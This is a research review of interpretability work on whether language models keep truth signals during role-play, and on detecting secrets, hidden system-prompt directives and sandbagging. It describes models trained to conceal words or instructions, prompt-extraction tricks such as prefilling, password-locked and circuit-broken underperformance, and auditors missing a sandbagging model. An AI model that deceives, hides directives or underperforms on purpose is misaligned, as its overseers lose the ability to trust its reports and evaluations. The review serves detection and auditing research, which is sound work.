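In their study of role-play, von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as a stance that the helpful assistant consistently expresses when it has no incentive to lie. The definition is based on behaviour, so it doesn't assume that models have beliefs in the way people do. Any reply that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie, even if it fits the role. This is broader than the ordinary sense of lying, which excludes an actor playing a flat-earther, because the aim is to catch false content, which can mislead a user whatever the reason for it. A detector built on this definition may raise false alarms on sarcasm and recital, as a later section discusses.

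The study discarded the questions that the assistant got wrong, so the assistant's default belief matches the truth on every remaining question. A probe that tracks what most written sources say would therefore do as well as one that tracks the model's own default. Questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong could distinguish the two kinds of probe.

### Fifteen personas, and a test that is too easy

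The dataset has 15 anti-factual personas, roles whose beliefs contradict established facts. Five are real-world roles, such as the flat-earther and an astrologer; five are fictional, such as a wizard from Harry Potter; and five are historical, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer. The prompts could describe a character but could not tell the model how to answer. An AI pipeline wrote the questions from human examples, another model filtered the replies, and the first author checked what remained.

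This left 1,486 yes-or-no questions, about 100 per persona. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question twice in a short sentence, once as the assistant and once in character, giving 8,916 replies. A question was kept only if all three models fully adopted the role, so the results don't cover cases where a model only partly adopted it.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception, an adapted version of one of them, and a new probe of their own. All the probes are linear and differ mainly in their training data. To calculate AUROC, they treated replies that agree with the default belief as the positive cases.

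In the first test, each reply followed the prompt that had produced it, and most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true reply came after the assistant prompt and every false one after a persona prompt, so a probe could have scored a perfect 1 by detecting only the prompt.

The repair is called shared-persona prefill. The researchers put both replies after the same persona prompt, as if the model had just written them in character. For the question of whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the conspiracy theorist's prompt precedes the in-character reply that the government faked it in one copy, and the assistant's reply that it was real in the other. These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

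| What the probe learned from | Each reply under its own prompt | Both replies under the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Facts stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie or not | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
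| The new training data | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Scores well below 0.5 need an explanation, because a probe that had merely lost the signal would be guessing. Suppose that a probe's score is

$$s = \alpha T + \beta P + \gamma C,$$

where $T$ is 1 for a true reply, $P$ is 1 for the assistant prompt, and $C$ is 1 for a reply that does what its prompt asks. In the first test both replies comply, so the true one leads by $\alpha + \beta$. Under the shared persona prompt, $P$ is the same for both and only the false reply complies, so the true one leads by $\alpha - \gamma$. If the probe responds more to compliance than to truth, it ranks the false reply higher.

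The same sum predicts that such a probe will do better when both replies follow the assistant prompt, because the lead becomes $\alpha + \gamma$. In that condition, the "Did you lie?" probe's score rose from 0.328 to 0.991. Seven of the nine earlier versions scored higher than under the persona prompt, so the failures don't come simply from pairing a reply with a prompt that didn't produce it.

### Three confounder tests

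Von Klinski and colleagues built three tests to find out what the earlier probes were tracking. In each test, a probe that tracked a suspected confounder instead of the truth would give the wrong answer.

The first possible confound is likelihood, because true replies usually have a higher probability than false ones and a probe could learn to detect probable text instead of truth. In the test for this confound, the model reads a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and nearly all the earlier answers are wrong. By the last question, the false answer is always more likely than the true one.

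In the persona-belief test, the system prompt describes a character, such as Nora, who privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. A probe that tracks the character's belief will rank 13 above 42.

In the compliance test, the system prompt requires answers in square brackets. The two candidate replies to "What is 7+6?" are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

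| What the probe learned from | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie or not | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
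| The new training data | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The earlier probes did worst on the compliance test. In Llama, only one scored above 0.5, and it was built from a single pair of answers to "Are you being deceptive?". Its developers had reversed its direction because that worked better in their experiments. The same probe scored 0.000 on persona belief.

The new probe was trained on plain true and false statements about city locations, Spanish words and chemical symbols, in affirmative and negated form. It was also trained on examples in which the system prompt told the model to answer "No" whatever the question, and the user asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" was still labelled honest and "No" deceptive. Of the probability shared by these two answers, the model gave more than 99% to the wrong answer it was told to give, so the probe could not learn the labels just by tracking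 how likely an answer was or whether it followed instructions.

In a step-by-step comparison, a probe trained on bare statements scored 0.607 under the shared persona prompt. Reading the activations at the marker that ends the reply, instead of at the statement's last word, raised the score to 0.898. Putting the training statements in chat format changed it little, to 0.885, and adding the forced wrong answers raised it to 0.976. Most of the gain on the personas therefore came from the choice of token, but only the forced wrong answers fixed the result on the compliance test.

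Perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are expected, since the training data deliberately reversed both. The persona-belief result is more informative because none of the training examples involved a persona. The new probe also scored well on the other models under the shared persona prompt, with 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.988 on Gemma 4 31B. For the flat-earther alone, it scored 0.992 in Llama, 0.854 in Gemma 3 and 0.998 in Gemma 4.

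There are probably more confounders to find. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests, but its score fell from 1.000 to 0.171 when both replies followed the persona prompt.

One candidate is the wording of the replies, which differ in tone because the assistant wrote all the true ones and the character wrote all the false ones. The assistant's reply about the Moon landing appeals to evidence and expert consensus, while the conspiracy theorist's begins with "It's obvious".

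Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometry of Lies* that wording can account for much of the success in detecting a different kind of lie. Their hardest test includes models that deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question although their earlier answers showed that they know it. In Llama 3.3 70B, checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. They then compared only replies with the exact text "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were false and 112 honest. On these replies, directions in Llama's middle layer built by contrasting deceptive and honest roles did no better than random directions.

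A direction was built from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated the false denials from the true ones on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. Some models therefore seem to keep an internal trace of being able to answer a question while denying it, although the two sets of questions also differed, which could explain the separation.

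The new persona probe is less prone to this problem than the directions built from roles, because it was trained on sentences such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", which have no assistant's tone to associate with truth. A text-only baseline on the replies would still be useful.

### Whether the default answer forms before the reply

The new probe reads the marker that ends the reply, after the model has processed its own answer, such as the flat-earther's claim that the Earth is flat. The result shows that the model still sorts finished statements by its default standard, but not that it worked out "round" before writing "flat". The role might have led the model straight to "flat", with no earlier answer to override, and the conflict might have registered only afterwards.

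Testing this requires activations from before the reply. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) recorded them while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B followed an instruction to judge statements incorrectly. Probes on the last token before the reply predicted well whether the model would answer "True" or "False", with accuracy peaking around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues suggest that the factual signal survives and that later layers switch the answer, but accept that probes can't prove this.

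Their results give little support to that suggestion. There are only two possible answers, so a probe that can read the planned lie can recover the truth by elimination, even if the model settled on the lie by layer 14 and kept no separate record of the correct answer.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, avoided this problem by asking for a lie with many possible answers. When Llama 3.1 8B had to lie about the capital of Australia, the logit lens showed "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at the chat-template tokens before the reply. Disabling the MLPs at those tokens in early and middle layers often made the model tell the truth. With 12 of its 1,024 attention heads disabled instead, the model gave false answers no more often than it does by ordinary error.

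Interfering with the template tokens may effectively delete the instruction to lie, because those tokens attend to it at around layers 11 and 12. That would bring back "Canberra" whether or not the model had already computed it. The candidates that Huan and colleagues highlight are false ones, so the experiment is better evidence that the model prepares the lie early than that it suppresses a finished true answer.

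A more direct test would be to run the hypothetical study described earlier, using questions with several possible answers and a probe on the activations just before the reply.

### Prompted roles and trained ones

A role prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it may affect what the model treats as true less than training does. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared role prompts with training in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using 15 historical characters. For each character, they wrote false statements that the person would probably have accepted and others on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that a luminiferous aether transmits light. Because all the statements are false, if the role makes a truth probe score the accepted ones higher than the rejected ones, the role has changed how the model represents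 them.

The probe's scale sets the average for false statements at 0 and the average for true ones at 1. With a system prompt, Qwen 3 8B adopted the character's identity 96% of the time, but the probe scores of accepted falsehoods rose by only 0.033 relative to rejected ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers raised the score of accepted falsehoods by 0.05, to 0.43, while true statements from the same era scored 0.86.

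A behavioural test gave a similar result. After the fine-tuned Llama made a false claim in character, the researchers challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It stood by the claim 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims, and it often backed down without dropping the character.

Heavier training had larger effects. One method distils a written description of a character into the model and then trains it on self-descriptions in that character's voice. Llama models trained this way defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time. Probe scores for those beliefs rose by 0.12 to 0.20, depending on the layer, relative to the rejected falsehoods.

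The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly across many subjects. In Llama, statements that denied historical atrocities or praised their perpetrators rose by 0.28. Across all the topics tested, the misaligned model defended false claims 56% of the time.

The probe has some trouble with outdated theories, the statements that matter most here. Their score of 0.43 is almost halfway to "true", and fine-tuning accounts for only 0.05 of it. The probe must therefore have scored them fairly high before any role was involved, perhaps because they are plausible or appear often in old texts. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the probe may track something like likelihood. They also placed the statements in the user's turn, so the probe mostly measured how a model in character represents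 someone else's claim, although placing them in the model's own turn made no significant difference.

### Truth signals that change during a conversation

The strongest evidence against a stable default standard comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B with yes-or-no questions, using the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". Then they told the model it was "opposite day". After a few exchanges, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

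That could have been the compliance confounder again, since a false answer complies with the opposite-day prompt. So they retrained the probe on questions with and without the prompt, keeping the factual labels in both cases. This is essentially the same remedy as the forced wrong answers in the persona study.

They next replayed two written conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model comes to claim that it is conscious. In the other, it expounds the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. After each turn, they compared the probe's score $\phi$ for the factual answer $a_i^+$ to each question $q_i$ with its score for the false answer $a_i^-$:

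$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right].$$

A negative margin means that the false answers look more factual overall. The margin stayed positive throughout both conversations for general science questions but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's own answers followed the same pattern. After the chakras conversation, its accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on general facts and from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras.

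The chakras result is more persuasive than the qualia result. People can dispute whether "No" is the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?", and assistants usually deny it partly because training taught them to.

The changes were also easy to undo. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the representations swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Adding one exchange in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras partly reversed the shift. A science-fiction story about people living inside the Sun barely moved the margin, so reading false content isn't enough to cause the effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role and that its knowledge hadn't fundamentally changed. That is plausible, but a conversation can't alter stored knowledge anyway. These conversations changed how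 the activations ordered true and false answers.

Some movement along a truth direction is normal. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found sizeable shifts even from context that should be irrelevant to a statement's truth. But a shift that affects true and false answers equally would leave the margin unchanged, so the reversal needs a more specific cause.

It is also hard to reconcile with the 0.900 that the new persona probe achieved on the same model, Gemma 3 27B. Both probes learned to recognise facts while the model was instructed to answer incorrectly, and both tests compared true and false answers in the same context. However, the persona prompts are a single sentence, while the conversations contain many turns in which the model asserts the false view. The probes also read different tokens. Moving the reading to the end-of-reply marker greatly improved a related probe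 in Llama, so a probe on "Yes" or "No" could be missing a signal that appears one token later. The chakras conversation is also a single case. Running the persona probe on it would show whether the length of the role or the choice of token matters more.

### One belief or a belief for each role

These results could mean that a model has a single underlying belief about the shape of the Earth, which a role only hides. They could also mean that each role has its own beliefs, and that the default belief is the Assistant's. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) provides a basis for the second interpretation by treating the Assistant as one of many characters that a model can simulate. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) also treats personas as characters with broadly coherent beliefs, but gives the Assistant a privileged place among them.

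Results on the persona dataset suggest that models keep a single belief when assigned a role, at least for short prompts. The surviving signal doesn't seem to belong to the role itself. A flat-earther has to know what everyone else thinks in order to contradict it, but the new probe did just as well on characters with less need of the modern view, scoring 0.998 in Llama for a medieval physician.

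The new probe scored lowest on fictional roles in all three models, reaching only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard in Gemma 3. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) may explain why. It reports that probes for ordinary facts also detected truths within fiction, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. If a model represents "true in the story" much as it represents "true", a wizard's statement that winged horses exist will look partly true to a probe while the story is active.

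Their experiments also show how much the results depend on the labels. In one dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues label a true statement in this set as the lie, because the user expects a false one. Probes trained on ordinary facts scored about 0.55 on this set, but a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, which required it to treat a requested falsehood as honest. The persona study's training data instead labels a requested falsehood as a lie, and the probe trained on it also works.

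Both standards must therefore be readable from activations, and the training labels determine which one a probe picks up. Sturgeon and colleagues found something similar with historical beliefs. Their probe was 95.2% accurate at separating falsehoods a character would accept from ones the character would reject, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. The probe may partly have been recognising sentences that state old scientific theories, but the result is consistent with a model that represents what is true separately from what a character would say.

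This middle position explains more of the evidence than either reading alone. A model playing a role can represent internally both that a claim is false and that it suits the role, and a long enough conversation can weaken or reverse the signal that the claim is false on the topic being discussed. Calling that signal the model's real belief would also require evidence that the model uses it. Ying and colleagues found that steering Llama 3.1 8B along the truth direction common to all their datasets slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while steering along most directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened it.

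A base model would be a useful test case because it has no trained Assistant persona whose beliefs a truth probe could be detecting. Researchers could give the model a page from a flat-earth forum and compare the probe's scores for "round" and "flat" as the next claim. If "round" still scored higher, the default standard of truth would have to come from pretraining.

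## Secrets, hidden instructions and withheld ability

When a model gives clues to a secret word, its activations must carry the word, because good clues depend on it. By contrast, when a model plays a flat-earther, its activations may never represent the Earth as round, because the role doesn't require it. It is less clear whether an outsider can read the secret word from the activations, whether the word is still there when the model refuses to give clues, and whether the same applies to a model that withholds an ability rather than a fact.

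### Models trained to hint at a word

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues built such models around the game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without saying it (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each on conversations about a different common noun. In every conversation, the assistant gave hints, and the user guessed wrongly or asked for another hint. The noun never appeared, so each model had to infer it from what the hints had in common.

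To recover the word, they asked a model for hints and applied the logit lens to its reply at layer 32 of 42. They averaged the probability of each candidate word $w$ over the reply's $T$ tokens:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{softmax}\left(U^\top\, \text{LN}(r_t^{\,32})\right)_w.$$

They dropped any word the model had written, since it couldn't be the secret, and took the highest-scoring words that remained. In the "smile" model, the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37. The peaks often fell on tokens such as "a" and "the", where a noun could come next.

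They also applied a sparse autoencoder at the same layer and selected the features with the highest average strength across the reply. One of its roughly 16,000 features corresponded to "smile" and was strongly active on several tokens of a reply that never used the word.

For comparison, the researchers tried methods that need only text. In one, called prefilling, they wrote the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret word is", and let the model continue. In another, they gave the hints to a separate model, Gemma 3 12B, and asked it to guess.

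| Method | Models whose word came up in at least one of ten tries | Correct tries |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Prefilling, no game played | 15% | 2% |
| Prefilling after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 35% | 12% |
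| Logit lens, top five words | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 55% | 35% |

The two activation methods did clearly better than asking the model, but a model that only read the hints was right more than three times as often as the logit lens's top word. The top-five rows look more competitive partly because they allow five guesses per try, while the text methods get one.

Another possible explanation for the logit lens result is that the lens detects only the model's understanding of its own hints, not the secret behind them. Anyone who reads good hints for "smile" will think of smiling, and a model reading back its own hints might do the same.

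### Secrets a model denies having

The same group's follow-up on eliciting secret knowledge tested whether the logit lens only picks up what any model would infer from the hints. Cywiński and colleagues gave a small auditor model, Gemma 3 4B, one exchange with a Taboo model and asked it to guess the secret word. It was right 42% of the time with the hints alone and 84% of the time when they added the top words from the logit lens. When the added words came from the untuned Gemma's activations instead, accuracy fell to 19%. If the lens had only been picking up inferences from the hints, those words should have helped too.

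The follow-up added two other kinds of secret. In one set of models, each model learned from training data that the user was always a woman or always a man. A model that learned the user was a woman gives the figure for women when asked about daily iron intake, but replies that it can't tell when asked "What is my gender?" The other new model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an instruction in Base64, a simple code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by answering in the style of a telegram, but never reveals it.

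The harder test used direct demands for the secret, which the models usually refused. The figures for the word and the gender are the percentages of guesses that were correct. For the coded instruction, GPT-4 scored the auditor's best guess out of five for its similarity to the real instruction.

| What the auditor saw | Taboo word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
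| Plus top words from the logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Plus words whose embeddings are closest to the activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Plus descriptions of autoencoder features | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Plus a prefilled assistant reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Plus a prefilled user's turn | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

For the Taboo word, the logit lens went from doubling the auditor's success to being nearly useless. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without using its secret, so the word appears in the activations in only a fraction of refusals. The lens finds little trace of a secret unless the model is using it. In the copying experiments with forbidden words, the concept was likewise almost absent until the model needed it. The gender result is different, perhaps because a question about the user's gender makes the model retrieve the stored fact even when it declines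 to state it.

Text-only methods again worked best. In the last row, the researchers had the model write the user's side of the conversation, starting from words like "Yes, it's:". This works because the secrecy training applied to the assistant's replies and not to text in the user's voice. Prefilling did poorly on Taboo because training had strongly suppressed a particular English word. Asking for the secret in another language noticeably improved prefilling's results, so the training had blocked the word more than it had hidden the idea.

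Narrow training can inflate these results. In the first version of the follow-up, the Taboo and gender models were trained only on material about their secrets. This biased their activations towards the secret on all sorts of text, so the activation methods worked unrealistically well. The figures above come from models trained on ten times as much unrelated chat as secret material.

Better tools can find more. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of several models to answer plain-language questions about activations. They insert each saved activation $v$ at a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt, scaled to the size of the activation $h$ already there:

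$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The oracle then answers a question such as "What is the secret word?" On the Taboo models' replies to direct demands, it was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation method. On the coded instructions, it scored 59% compared with 52%. So the lens had missed some of the information in the activations behind the refusals. An oracle is a full language model and could in principle work out answers itself, but neither the demand nor a plain refusal contains the word. Its main weakness is that it guesses even when it has no grounds to, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it is often wrong.

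It is sometimes easier to detect that a model has a secret than to find out what the secret is. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes in words how fine-tuning has changed a model's activations. For every Taboo model based on Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, the descriptions included terms such as "secret word", "hint" or "conceal", mostly for tokens at the start of the prompt. Such terms were far less common with Gemma 3 12B. An auditor could learn from these descriptions that a model is withholding something without learning what it is.

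### Directives hidden in the prompt

A developer can also give a model a secret without any training, by putting an instruction in the system prompt and telling the model not to mention it. Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) studied this in *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, using eight models that write out their reasoning before answering. They wrote 100 pairs of system prompts, each pair consisting of a harmless and a harmful version. In one pair, an investment adviser favours diversified index funds in the harmless version and argues against diversification in the harmful one. Every prompt also banned phrases such as "based on my instructions".

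In three of the models, the researchers saved activations from prompts without the ban and trained a ridge probe to tell harmful directives from harmless ones. They then tested the probe on prompts with the ban, using tasks it had not seen. It was correct in all 39 cases in MiniMax-M2.5, all 87 in Qwen3-14B and all 65 in Qwen3-32B. Training with the ban and testing without it also gave perfect scores. Shi and colleagues conclude that a model under the ban still represents the directive but expresses it differently.

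The conclusion is probably right but unsurprising. The directive is in the prompt in plain English with or without the ban, so a probe can succeed by recognising its words. The probe also only had to separate two broad groups of prompts, not identify a particular directive. Shi and colleagues point out that the ban moves the activations at nearly a right angle to the probe's direction. Unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the angle explains the transfer but provides little evidence about concealment.

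A secret in the weights is a stronger test than one in the prompt, because nothing in the text reveals it. The Base64 model falls between the two, since its instruction is in the prompt but encoded. A tool that surfaces the decoded content has found something the model computed. On ordinary requests, words close to the activations raised the auditor's score from 24 to 49 in the trained model, but only to 27 in the untuned one.

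The models in Shi and colleagues' study concealed little. The ban covered talk of instructions, so a model could obey it while arguing openly for whatever the directive was meant to promote. Another language model that saw only the reasoning identified the specific target in 82% of harmful cases where a keyword search had found no disclosure. When it read reasoning from runs with no directive, it named the target 12% of the time.

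The steering experiment is more informative about how concealment works. It used a "hiding" vector, computed by subtracting activations on prompts without the ban from activations on prompts with it. In MiniMax-M2.5, moving from negative to positive steering cut the rate of explicit disclosure from 43.8% to 21.9%. The model followed its directive about as often as before, and the second model flagged its reasoning just as often. Negative steering made it recite instructions it had been concealing. The vector thus controls how much the model talks about the system prompt, while the directive operates separately.

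Some models also disclosed harmful directives more often than harmless ones. Qwen3-14B referred to its instructions, or to the ban itself, in 43.4% of harmful runs and 29.5% of harmless ones. When Shi and colleagues varied one factor at a time, both harm and a clash with the persona's expertise increased disclosure. When they analysed the two together, only the clash still predicted it, so harm may not be the reason for the difference.

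### How a model withholds an ability

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. It matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. Unlike a Taboo model, which has to use its secret while hiding it, a sandbagging model may not need to use the ability it is hiding.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it found the correct answer before giving a wrong one. In an example from *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a model adds 385 and 898, gets 1283, notes that this is option D, and submits A. When a model replies with a single letter and no reasoning, only its activations can show whether it found the correct answer first.

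Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, examined single-letter answers to multiple-choice science questions in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They made each model sandbag in four ways:

- A prompt told the model to give wrong answers.
- Fine-tuning taught it to answer wrongly unless a password appeared.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded wrong answers whenever the prompt announced an evaluation.
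- "Circuit breaking" took a password-locked model and retrained it so that, without the password, its middle-layer activations no longer resembled their earlier values.

In their causal model, early layers detect that the language model should underperform and encode this intent along one direction in the residual stream. A later layer uses this intent and the question to select an answer letter.

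They found the direction at each layer by subtracting average activations in the sandbagging condition from those in the honest condition, over 40 questions, and scaling the result to length 1. Call it $v$. Their intervention, a graft, replaces an activation's position along $v$ with the average honest value $t^*$:

$$r \leftarrow r + (t^* - r^\top v)\,v.$$

They measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

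$$R = \frac{A_g - A_s}{A_h - A_s}.$$

Here $A_h$ is the model's accuracy when honest, $A_s$ its accuracy when sandbagging and $A_g$ its accuracy when sandbagging with the graft. If these were 90%, 20% and 87%, $R$ would be 67/70, or about 96%. According to the causal model, a graft at a single layer should work only between the last layer that writes the intent and the first that commits to an answer letter. An earlier graft would fail because later layers write the intent again, and a later one would fail because the letter is already in the part of the residual stream that the graft doesn't change.

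Across the first three kinds of sandbagging, a graft at one layer recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs, with a median of 96% on questions not used to build or place it. The layer with the largest write was a good predictor of the best layer for the graft (correlation 0.84). The exact range of layers where the graft works was harder to predict. In one Llama run, the write was largest at layer 15 and the estimated commitment came near layer 22, but the graft worked from layer 11 to layer 19.

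A single graft did not always work. In one Qwen run, the model was still encoding its intent after it had begun to settle on an answer. One graft recovered 44%, while grafts at every layer in the upper two thirds of the network recovered 95%. In one Mistral run, intent and answer seemed to build up together over about 15 layers, and grafts at every layer in the upper two thirds recovered only 16%. Circuit breaking deliberately produces this pattern, and no single graft worked in any of its 15 runs.

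For the password-locked and circuit-broken models, Tan and colleagues then replayed the attention data that the password would have left behind. This restored all of the lost accuracy, but they also proved that it is equivalent to including the password. Like deleting the flat-earther sentence, it therefore can't show what survives while the lock is on. The locks were also crude, since a wrong password in the same format worked just as well as the right one.

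### Changes in how attention heads vary together

Tan and colleagues' method looks for one direction. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, looked instead at how attention heads relate to one another, borrowing a method from brain imaging. They recorded every head's output at the last token of the prompt for 400 general-knowledge questions, once with instructions to answer well and once with an incentive to fail. They then measured how closely each pair of heads $i$ and $j$ varied together from question to question:

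$$S_{ij} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k} \log\left(1 - \rho_{ij,k}^2\right),$$

where each $\rho_{ij,k}$ is the correlation along one pair of matched directions in the two heads' outputs. Heads that vary independently score 0, and the score rises steeply as a correlation approaches 1. They kept the top quarter of pairs as the links of a network and grouped the heads into communities according to the honest runs.

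Links within communities became rarer under sandbagging in all 16 combinations of four models and four grouping methods, by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. The communities came from honest runs, so any other condition might fit them slightly worse. Rewording the honest prompt changed their frequency by at most 0.24 points, which helps to rule out this explanation. But rewording is a much milder change than an incentive to fail, and a fairer comparison would have been, for example, an instruction to answer in character.

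Niyigaba and colleagues next disabled the heads that had lost the most links, only at the last token of the prompt. In all 16 combinations, this recovered more of the suppressed accuracy than disabling randomly chosen heads did, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. Adding this intervention to five worked examples in the prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 20% to 47% on MMLU, a broad exam, and from 13% to 47% on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions.

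A score can rise in this way without the ability returning. Under the incentive to fail, Llama scored only 6.5% on ARC-Challenge, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so any intervention that makes its answers more random will raise its score. When the researchers combined disabled heads with a prefilled reply, Llama reached 21.5%, still below chance. The 47% is too high to result from randomness alone. Niyigaba and colleagues say they haven't shown a causal link between the network pattern and sandbagging, and the pattern may just be a useful way to find heads that matter.

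### The auditing games of December 2025

Both studies started with models the researchers knew were sandbagging, and had honest runs for comparison. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging without knowing in advance which models were doing it. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners built five models, and another team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The builders could give any model distracting habits, but couldn't train it to evade detectors that read activations.

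The auditors trained their probes using a standard method. They told a model to pretend to be either honest or dishonest, gave it true and false statements, and trained a probe to tell the two instructions apart.

| Model | What it did | What the probes showed |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Imitated a weaker model on most tests unless given a password | Raised scores on many tests |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking challenges, and overused double negatives | False alarms, and no rise when sandbagging |
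| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives and repeated answer options | False alarms |
| Maple | Benign, but switched languages while reasoning | Raised scores against a small set of ordinary chats, but not against a larger one |
| Yew | Benign copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing | No consistent rise |

In 160 person-hours, without permission to train the models, the auditors classified one of the five correctly. They suspected all three benign models, and the only one they declared fit to deploy, Cedar, was not benign. Their probes had flagged Cedar, but they didn't trust the probes because double negatives set them off in other models and the auditors had no clean way to correct for this.

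Some of their caution was justified. Cedar's probe scores were higher when it was sandbagging than when the password unlocked it, even after accounting for which answers were right, which suggests that the probes responded to a general state rather than to individual false answers. At noughts and crosses, the probes indicated more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered. Such a signal may show that an override is active, but it doesn't show what the model would otherwise have answered, so it is at best a trace in a weak sense.

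After the game, knowing which models were which, the researchers tried other activation methods. Probes trained on sandbagging did about as well as the deception probes, and also missed Oak. Sparse autoencoders found features for hedging and programming errors in both sandbagging models. But in ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, one of the strongest features on the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, which would also have looked suspicious. Adding noise to a model's weights, which can disrupt sandbagging, multiplied its best score by an average of 1.09 where it was sandbagging and 1.04 where it wasn't.

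Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration worked best, restoring all of Cedar's hidden performance and, in a test after the game, all of Oak's. It was less effective at distinguishing the two from benign models, since Baobab also gained 10 points on a hard science test. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking challenges, but its password raised its score by only 13, so most of that gain wasn't recovered hidden ability. A later section covers detecting sabotage during ordinary work.

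### Whether the correct answer comes first

Tan and colleagues' grafts are cleaner evidence that a suppressed ability persists, because they don't change the weights. A graft also sets one number to the same value for every question, so it can't supply the answer to any particular question. The correct answers must come from the rest of the activations and the layers that follow. When Gemma was instructed to deceive, as described earlier, removing features mostly pushed it towards "False", whereas the grafts restored the right answer to most questions. The same graft direction worked similarly well on a second set of science questions.

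These results don't show that the model had worked out the correct answer before giving a wrong one. If the causal model is right, the graft works because the model has not yet computed an answer. The graft changes the intent, and later layers then compute the honest answer. Without it, those layers might go directly to a wrong letter. The disposition to answer correctly would then be finkish, in the sense used earlier, because the state leading to the correct letter never forms.

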